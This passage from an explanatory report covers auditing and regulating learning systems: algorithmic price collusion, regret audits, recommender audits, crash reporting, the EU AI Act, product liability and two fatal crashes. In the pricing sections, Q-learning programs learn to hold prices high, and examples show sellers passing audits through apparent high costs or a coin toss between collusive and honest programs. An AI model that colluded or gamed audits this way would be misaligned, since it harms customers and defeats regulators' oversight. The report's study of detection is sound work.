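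Each firm leaves its price to a Q-learning program. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Last period's two prices can combine in 225 ways, and for each combination the table holds an estimate of the future profit from each of the 15 prices, 3,375 entries in all. After each period the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\Big[\text{profit} + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\Big]$$

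Here $s$ is last period's pair of prices, $p$ the price the program chose, $s'$ the new pair, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\alpha$ the rate at which new experience replaces old. The program mostly picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest entry. The programs can't communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0 percent, the competitive level, to 100 percent, the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, average profit ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In their main experiment, it was 85 percent with two firms, 64 with three and 56 with four. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the two-firm experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). The average price was about 1.78, about 20 percent above the competitive price.

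Calvano and colleagues point out that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that optimise badly can also charge too much. They therefore made the programs short-sighted, and the profit gain fell to 16 percent. They also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Both had been charging 1.78, and the rival responded by dropping its price to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of sessions, the program forced to cut its price lost more from the cut than it gained. Calvano and colleagues call the rival's response a punishment, which economists expect to find behind a cartel.

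Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response to a price cut, but they doubt that it is a punishment. When they forced one program to *raise* its price, the rival also cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, although a cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more. In 914 pairs, prices would have recovered from any disturbance, because every possible combination eventually led back to the same place. The high prices lasted because neither program tried a longer plan of price changes that anticipated its rival's reactions, which could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average.

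Calvano and colleagues had considered a mechanical explanation like this but thought it unlikely because, after a small price cut, both programs cut prices further before raising them again. The newer result about price rises weakens that argument, though both teams agree that customers pay too much.

An auditor with only the price history couldn't settle the dispute, because it would show two firms charging about 1.78 every period, with no price cut and therefore no response to one. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) shows that if the firms let her query their frozen policies, she could map which prices follow which and look for bottlenecks, states through which most paths back to the usual prices must pass. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning policies, the paper's three main measures had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 (ignoring sign) with the profit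 gain. The measures miss collusion in which a single price cut ends cooperation for good.

The simulations also differ from how real shops set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Q-learning is also slow. At one price change an hour, a million periods would take 114 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

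### An audit based on missed profit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that requires neither access to a seller's pricing program nor a theory of how it colludes. The audit tests whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller in real competition should find and use such opportunities. One that repeatedly fails to do so is either colluding or optimising badly, and they argue that a regulator can reasonably forbid both because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

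For every round, the seller must keep a record of the price it posted, the quantity it sold, and the probability that its program would choose each possible price. The auditor needs the probabilities to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller didn't post. She can do this only if the program sometimes tries those prices at random.

Suppose a shop can charge €4, €5 or €6, and a rival charges €6. The shop's program picks €6 with probability 80 percent and each of the other prices with probability 10 percent. After 1,000 customers, the records look like this:

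| Price | Customers offered it | Customers who bought | Estimated buyers if all 1,000 had seen it | Profit per customer if the cost is €2 | Profit per customer if the cost is €3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4 | 100 | 70 | 700 | €1.40 | €0.70 |
| €5 | 100 | 60 | 600 | €1.80 | €1.20 |
| €6 | 800 | 320 | 400 | €1.60 | €1.20 |

To get the fourth column, the auditor divides the sales at each price by the probability of posting that price. For the sixty sales at €5, this gives $60 / 0.1 = 600$.

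She then takes each price the shop used and asks which single replacement would have earned the most. If the product costs the shop €2, replacing €6 with €5 would have earned another €0.20 from each of those customers, and replacing €4 with €5 another €0.40. The missed profit per customer, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret, is:

$$0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.20$$

The auditor usually doesn't know the shop's cost, so she uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the shop look best. If the cost is €3, prices of €5 and €6 earn the same profit, and the only missed profit comes from the experiments at €4. Regret falls to $0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.05$.

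The shop passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is at most twice the regulator's target. With a target of 6 cents and a margin of 6 cents, the limit is 12 cents. If €3 is a plausible cost, the shop's total is 11 cents and it passes. If the regulator knows that the cost can't exceed €2.50, the lowest possible regret is 12.5 cents, so the total is 18.5 cents and the shop fails.

A pass therefore shows that the shop's prices were close to the best available to it at *some* plausible cost. It doesn't show that the prices were low, or that nobody made an agreement. It also applies only to the period in the records. In one of Hartline and colleagues' later examples, a seller tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or an honest one, and passes if it ends up running the honest one.

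### How much data, and what the audit misses

Hartline and colleagues give a number of rounds that is enough to keep each kind of error below 5 percent:

$$T = 2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{0.05}\Big)\Big(\frac{k\,p_{\max}}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\rho_{\min}}+1\Big)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible prices (3 for the shop), $p_{\max}$ is the highest price (€6), $r$ is the target regret (€0.06) and $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the program tries any price (0.1). With these figures, the formula gives about 128 million customers, which would take four years for a website that serves one customer a second. If the program tried €4 and €5 only 5 percent of the time each, the number would be nearly four times as high. The formula gives a cautious upper bound, so fewer customers may be enough, but the method clearly suits busy online markets better than corner shops.

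The first version of the audit also required sellers to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped that rule. If the shop never posts €5, the auditor now assumes that €5 would have sold as well as €4, the nearest lower price in the records. The auditor then estimates 700 buyers at €5 when the true number is 600, which makes the shop look worse than it is and gives it a reason to try €5.

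Uncertainty about costs is the more serious weakness. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers that settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, estimated regret was 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was 0.003, below the threshold. The program had not been told to fake its costs, but its prices looked like those of an honest seller with higher costs. An investigator can narrow the range of possible costs by checking invoices, and Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring suppliers of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter.

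Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, argue that an auditor who examines one firm at a time can miss collusion entirely. Suppose two bidders in an auction each choose bids evenly spread between 0 and 1. Each bidder's own history looks the same whether they choose independently or always make the same bid. But the higher bid averages 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the seller loses a quarter of the revenue when they match bids.

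Comparing the bidders with each other can reveal the link, but honest bidders also move together because they react to the same news. Using 24 days of records from auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, Xu and colleagues found that a test would need a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to avoid flagging too many honest pairs. In their experiment, two copies of the same language model bidding for different firms had a correlation of only 0.05. They also argue that the regret audit would miss this conduct, though this argument rests partly on a conjecture about how noisy honest bidding is. Their agents were language models instructed through prompts, not trained to bid by reinforcement learning.

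### What American law forbids

Even perfect evidence that two programs had learned to keep prices high might not prove collusion in an American court. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion in US law requires an agreement, so high prices that separate programs reach without communicating are generally lawful. The cases so far have involved people who made an agreement or shared a supplier. In one, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement.

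The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents and could train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data was at least a year old. There is no public evidence that RealPage's software uses reinforcement learning.

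Newer laws mostly target shared software too:

- San Francisco banned this kind of rent-setting software in 2024.
- New York State's ban took effect in December 2025. It covers software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them.
- California's law has applied to all industries since January 2026. It forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends.
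- A US Senate bill of 2024, whose summary *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) quotes, would have banned pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' confidential data, and created an audit tool for enforcers. It did not pass, and its sponsor reintroduced it in 2025.

Two shops that separately train their own programs on public prices would probably fall outside all of these laws. Extending the laws to cover them is difficult because a competitive seller also needs to watch its rivals. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) suggests distinguishing the information a seller needs to optimise from information that predictably helps sellers coordinate. A regret audit doesn't depend on this distinction, but none of these laws requires a seller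 to keep the probabilities that the audit needs.

### Recommendations on other people's screens

A shop's prices are usually the same for everyone, but a recommender shows each user something different, so an outsider has to collect the records from individual users' screens.

Auditors can create test accounts, give each a scripted history and log what the platform recommends. The campaign group Global Witness did this before Germany's election in February 2025, with accounts that followed the four largest parties and their leaders. Of the political posts recommended from accounts the testers didn't follow, 78 percent on TikTok and 64 percent on X supported the far-right AfD. But the test used only a few accounts, and the AfD's supporters may have posted more or attracted more replies. A recommender that ranked posts by popularity, with no learning, could produce the same pattern.

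Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closer to isolating the recommender in a study of YouTube published in 2024. Their automated accounts first copied the viewing histories of real people. Some then kept copying those people's choices, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material, especially when they had copied a heavily partisan viewer. This suggests that the viewers' own preferences accounted for most of what they watched, though years of recommendations may have shaped those preferences. Part of YouTube's recommender has used reinforcement learning, but it may no longer do so.

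The other way is to ask real users to donate their data, by downloading it from the platform or installing a browser extension. Donors are volunteers and may differ from other users, but their histories are real. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected data from 22,722 YouTube users for a 2022 report. It found that pressing "dislike" prevented only 12 percent of unwanted recommendations, while pressing "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent. Mozilla could measure these effects because its extension randomly assigned users different buttons, including one that sent YouTube no feedback.

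An extension can also change what people see. In an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used one to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, without needing X's permission. Showing fewer hostile political posts made people feel warmer towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that the order of posts affects people, but not why X's own system chose the order it did.

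### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights to this information. The act applies whether or not a recommender uses reinforcement learning, and its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their recommenders create, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and pay for an independent audit every year. The platform chooses the auditor, who gives an opinion on whether the platform has met each duty.

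Researchers can ask for data that is already public on the platform. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also apply for internal data to study risks to society. The European Commission and national regulators can go further and order a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender.

Much of the enforcement so far has concerned access to records. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for similar obstruction.

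Two other cases concern recommenders more directly. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender, and a year later it widened its investigation to cover X's move to a recommender based on its Grok language model.

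The Commission's announcements in these cases don't state what either recommender maximises, though officials may know more from confidential documents. The public got its clearest view of such an objective in 2023, when Twitter (now X) published much of its recommender's code. The program predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, then added the predictions together using fixed weights. The weight was 13.5 for a reply, 0.5 for a like and −369 for a report of abuse, so one expected reply raised a post's score as much as 27 expected likes. Anyone could debate that choice without studying users' feeds. However, the program was a prediction model with hand-set weights, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Public documents don't establish whether TikTok uses reinforcement learning to choose what its users see.

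### Crash reports and missing miles

Automated vehicles leave fewer records than recommenders, but the important ones are harder to overlook. Since 2021 the US agency NHTSA has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was active in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the June 2025 version, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send a person to hospital. For automated driving systems, they must also report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds \$1,000. The order applies to all such systems, regardless of how they were built.

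The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so ten crashes could come from a safe fleet that drives a lot or a dangerous one that drives very little. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operating domain, and the description of what happened. An investigator needs all three to determine whether a new policy caused a crash.

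Reports can also leave out facts without a reader being able to tell. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a \$1.5 million penalty.

To compare a fleet with human drivers, researchers combine crash reports with mileage that the company discloses. Suppose a fleet has 40 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.8 per million miles, and police records for the same cities show 2.0 per million miles for human drivers. The fleet's rate then looks 60 percent lower. But people don't report every crash to the police. If the records miss 32 percent of injury crashes, the human rate is about 2.9 per million miles and the fleet's is 73 percent lower.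 The researchers must also compare driving on the same kinds of road, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

Waymo's researchers made these kinds of adjustments in a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark. Waymo conducted the study itself, but outsiders can check the crash counts against NHTSA's records. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a claim about fatalities alone would require 275 million miles without a death, far more than the study covered.

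Even if the figure is exactly right, it describes a whole service. Waymo's cars have laser sensors and detailed maps, staff can guide them remotely, and they have no human driver who could be drunk. Waymo has published research that combines imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell how much of the cars' driving comes from that research. The crash rate is therefore weak evidence about whether training a policy by reinforcement learning makes a car safer.

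### Was it the policy?

Attributing harm to a learned policy requires some idea of what would have happened without it, which a comparison group can sometimes provide. *Learning to Charge More* cites research finding that when German petrol stations adopted pricing software, their margins rose only in markets with more than one station. Better demand prediction alone should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but the researchers had to infer from pricing changes which stations used it, and they couldn't see how it worked.

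The pump's deployers could make a better comparison by updating the controller in only some towns. Suppose 15 of the 30 towns install a new version in November and the other 15 keep the old one. Spills rise from 2 to 6 per 1,000 nights in the towns with the new version, and from 2 to 5 in the others. Winter probably explains three of the four extra spills, and the new version at most about one. The comparison would be stronger if the developer had chosen the 15 towns at random. If all 30 had updated on the same day, nobody could separate the new version's effect from winter's.

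An investigator who has the old version of the controller could also run it on the readings from the night of a flood. Suppose the old version would have switched the pump off at two in the morning, when the new version left it on. The tank would then have filled differently, so the readings logged after that don't apply to the old version, and she needs a simulator to find out whether the street would have stayed dry.

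Hartline and colleagues' audit avoids this problem because it changes one price at a time, leaves out rivals' later responses, and uses the seller's random experiments. A pump log can't provide the same evidence, because preventing the flood might require keeping the pump off for an hour, which is 12 decisions in a row. If the controller took the opposite action at random one time in ten, it would make all 12 of those choices about once in a trillion attempts. The utility therefore needs to keep every version of the controller it has run, with the dates and the readings each one received, and the developer needs to keep a simulator that can replay them.

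## How are duties and liability divided between developer and deployer?

The water utility may delete the controller's readings because it expects the developer to keep them, and discover the mistake after a flood. The law can prevent such misunderstandings by assigning duties to each party in advance. If someone is harmed, liability rules determine who pays, and a party may have to pay even if it met all its duties.

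### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not they use reinforcement learning. The high-risk category includes safety components used in supplying water, so the pump controller might qualify. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, says that a system used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation is not a safety component. A developer could argue that the pump controller fits this description because it only saves electricity. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The developer's argument would therefore be stronger if a float switch reliably prevented floods than if the switch jammed in frost.

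The table summarises the main duties for a high-risk system. The deployer's duties come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints part of the list of provider duties.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, writes the technical documentation and instructions, has the system's conformity assessed | Assigns competent people with the authority to oversee the system; employers inform affected workers |
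| During use | Monitors the system after sale and corrects faults | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, checks that any input data it controls are suitable |
| If a risk appears | Takes corrective action and informs the authorities | Informs the developer and the authority, and suspends use |
| Records | Keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

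Some of these duties depend on preparations that the act doesn't specify. A utility can suspend the pump controller only if it has another way to run the pump, such as the old rule with its 40 and 90 percent thresholds. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a hazard that appears only in winter. If the street floods in January and the neighbours sue in September, the utility may have lawfully deleted the readings, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

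These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including water supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many physical controllers will never come directly under them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the act applies in full to AI in products such as toys and medical devices, but mostly leaves motor vehicles, aircraft and trains to the laws for those sectors. The July amendments moved machinery into the group covered mainly by sector laws.

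Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If the developer lawfully supplies one unit before the start date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A pump controller installed in one town in November 2027 could therefore be sold to the other 29 towns in 2028. The exemption ends when the developer significantly changes the design, and it is unclear whether retraining the policy every six weeks counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include a municipal utility, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

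### When the deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on all the developer's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways for this to happen:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, though a contract may leave the duties with the developer.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

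The original developer then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since July, the act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The duty to help does not apply if the developer clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

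Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a case that closely resembles retuning a reward. A retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. The retailer's staff use the vendor's settings page to change the weights of the ranking criteria and lower the score needed for the shortlist. This may change the risk to applicants, even though the staff add no code or data.

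The paper doesn't give a definite answer for this case. It calls for the EU's AI Office to publish examples of changes that do and don't count, as European regulators have done for medical software. The answer depends largely on what the vendor included in its first assessment. If the vendor assessed a wide range of weights, the retailer can adjust them freely. If it assessed only one setting, any change could make the retailer the provider. A developer can therefore decide, before any sale, how much of the later work its customers will have to do.

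Under the EU's general guide to product rules, whoever modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This helps much less with a learned controller, because retraining on a new reward can change the policy's behaviour in any situation. If the utility halved the pump's spill penalty, it wouldn't have to retest the float switch, but it would have to repeat nearly all the tests of the policy.

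### Changes fixed in advance

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the developer determined it in advance, had it covered by the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Without this exception, a controller that keeps learning could need a new assessment every few weeks.

A developer cannot list every policy that a controller might learn, but it can fix the learning procedure and the limits on the result. The pump's developer might document that it will retrain the controller every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, keep the reward function unchanged, and release a new version only if it never spills in 30,000 fresh simulated nights, including nights with frost. A version trained this way that passes the test would stay within the plan. Lowering the spill penalty would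 take a version outside the plan even if it passed, because the plan fixes the reward function.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable scheme for medical devices, few of which are known to use reinforcement learning. A manufacturer may include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and changes that adapt a device to a single hospital.

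The schemes differ most in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, developers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including water supply, so the same company can set the limits and decide they are adequate.

Even a sensible plan can miss effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's surgical risk. Its developer recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But two other systems use its scores, one to suggest doses of anaesthetic and the other to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. Both were validated using the old scores, and the new ones have a different meaning. The alarm may work less well, although nobody has changed it or made a substantial modification to any of the systems.

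### The roles in the UK Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates separate legal roles, whether or not a vehicle's software uses reinforcement learning. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself and for keeping it safe throughout its use. The user-in-charge, who sits in the vehicle ready to take over, can't be prosecuted for the way it drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. But she remains responsible for insurance, and for driving once the vehicle has properly asked her to take over. If a vehicle can travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

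This division makes it easier to decide in advance who is responsible for a mistake. The EU's approach requires more investigation, because responsibility may depend on whether a change was foreseen.

Under a British act of 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays the people the vehicle injures while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the owner made software changes that the policy forbids, the insurer can refuse to cover the owner's own injuries. It must still pay other victims, but may reclaim that money from the owner.

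### An accident in a warehouse

Suppose a developer sells a controller for robots that carry shelves around a warehouse. Its reward function subtracts 50 points whenever a robot passes too close to a person. Going around the person loses only about 20 points in missed deliveries, so the robots learn to go around. To speed up deliveries, the warehouse firm cuts the penalty to 5 points and retrains the policy, and the robots learn to squeeze past. The instructions limit the robots to aisles where only trained staff walk, but the firm also sends them into the loading bay, where one breaks a visiting lorry driver's leg.

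The robots are machinery, so the product-safety rules come from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Under that law, a modification "by physical or digital means" is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to improve stability or strength.

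Lowering the penalty meets the first two conditions. If the robots now pass people so closely that their laser scanners can't stop them in time, the firm should have added scanners and changed the safety controls, so the modification is substantial. Warren Forensics' *Machinery Directive VS Machinery Regulation* (2025) explains that whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. In that case, the warehouse firm should have assessed the retuned robots as if it had built them.

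Changing one fact at a time can change the answer:

- If the developer's manual allowed any penalty from 5 to 100 points, it planned for this setting, and remains responsible for the robots' safety at 5 points.
- If the firm left the reward alone and only sent the robots into the loading bay, it modified nothing. The developer is still the manufacturer, and the firm answers for ignoring the instructions. But manufacturers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a robot that carries goods is quite likely to end up in a loading bay.
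- If the scanners could still stop the retuned robots in time, and the accident happened because one scanner was dirty, the third condition fails. The developer remains the manufacturer even though the firm increased the risk. The firm answers for poor maintenance.
- If the controller moved no robots but assigned jobs to workers according to their recorded speed, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses would cover it. From December 2027 the firm would have the deployer's duties, and an unplanned change to the reward could make it the provider.

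The deployer's duties are less clear for the robots than for the system that assigns jobs. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, developers' logs, monitoring and incident reports. The Commission isn't required to carry over Article 25, on when a firm becomes a provider, or Article 26, on deployers' duties. As an employer, the warehouse firm must still provide safe and suitable equipment under existing EU law.

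The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition as independent of those in other product laws. The learned controller could meet the AI Act's definition because its failure endangers people. The Machinery Regulation's definition covers only parts that are sold separately and intended to perform a safety function, which might include the scanners but not the controller.

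### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused her injury or damaged her private property, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive counts software as a product, including software supplied over the internet. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

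A developer normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or substantial modifications under its control. If the pump's developer retrains the controller remotely and the new version floods the street, it can't defend itself by showing that the original version worked well.

Claimants also get help with evidence. Once a claimant has made her case plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Several rules then let the court presume what she can't prove, unless the developer disproves it:

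- If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

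After two floods in one year, the neighbours below the tank could ask the court for the training logs. A developer who withheld them would risk a finding that its product was defective. The rules help less if nobody kept the logs, because a court can only order a company to hand over what it has.

A deployer is not liable under the directive for running a product badly, although it may be liable for negligence under national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove against developers and deployers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The table shows the lorry driver's most promising claim under different sets of facts.

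| Changed fact | Most promising claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Against the warehouse firm | A substantial modification can make it liable as a manufacturer |
| The manual allowed a penalty of 5 | Against the developer | The developer sold robots that were unsafe at a permitted setting |
| The firm kept the original reward | Against the firm for negligence, and perhaps against the developer | The firm ignored the instructions, but the developer may have had to expect it |
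| The developer retrained the robots remotely at the firm's request | Against the developer | The change was under its control |
| A dirty scanner caused the collision | Against the firm for negligence, and perhaps against the developer | The firm should have cleaned it, but a scanner that gives no warning may be defective |

If the robot had hit one of the firm's own employees, an accident insurance scheme might pay first. In Germany, for example, injured workers generally can't sue their employer unless it acted intentionally. A claim against the developer would still be possible.

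All these answers depend on national law, because each member state must write the directive into its own rules by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there can't sue a company directly under the directive, though courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

By default, a developer isn't liable for a defect that couldn't have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence matters for learned controllers, and national laws may differ on it. The directive lets member states restrict it or keep existing exclusions, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old rules. Whether a victim of unexpected behaviour is compensated could therefore depend on the country.

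### Can a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they can predict its behaviour and have enough control over it. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator meets those conditions. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

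Reinforcement learning fits his argument especially well. A controller that learns while in use has to try actions whose results it doesn't know, so some mistakes are part of the method. He gives the example of a learning lift system that works well for a while and then strands an executive for half an hour, even though no programmer made an error.

Chapman and colleagues describe the same problem in their fishery example. If the fish stock collapses after managers follow a learned controller's quotas, a negligence claim again depends on foreseeability. They note that foreseeability was already ambiguous in environmental cases and expect reinforcement learning to distort the concept further.

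Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which blame falls on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, neither of which involved a learned controller.

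The main reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for choosing to build and deploy machines they can't fully predict. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that complex technology doesn't inevitably create a responsibility gap, because people decide how to assign responsibility as they develop the technology. On this view, a utility that installs a learning controller without a reliable float switch can't excuse a flood by saying that nobody knew what the controller would learn.

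Matthias could answer that taking a risk is different from causing a particular harm. Suppose two towns install the same controller with the same precautions, and only one floods. If blame depends on the choice to deploy, both towns deserve the same amount, which many people would find hard to accept. But the flooded households can still get compensation, since product liability doesn't require anyone to deserve blame. The gap Matthias describes matters more for punishment, and for the feeling that somebody should apologise, than for compensation. It affects compensation mainly through the defence for undiscoverable defects.

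### The crashes in Tempe and Key Largo

Two fatal crashes show how American institutions have divided blame in practice. Neither is known to have turned on reinforcement learning.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and had delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid false alarms. Uber had disabled the carmaker's emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one.

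The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family.

This outcome supports Elish's account, because the only person convicted was the one closest to the controls. Vasquez still bore some responsibility, since watching the road was her job. The crash doesn't leave the gap Matthias described, because investigators traced it to decisions by identifiable people, such as the delay before braking and the smaller crew.

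The second crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car drove through an intersection and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and later admitted he had not been watching the road.

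On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at \$129 million, so Tesla's share was about \$43 million. The jury added \$200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about \$243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

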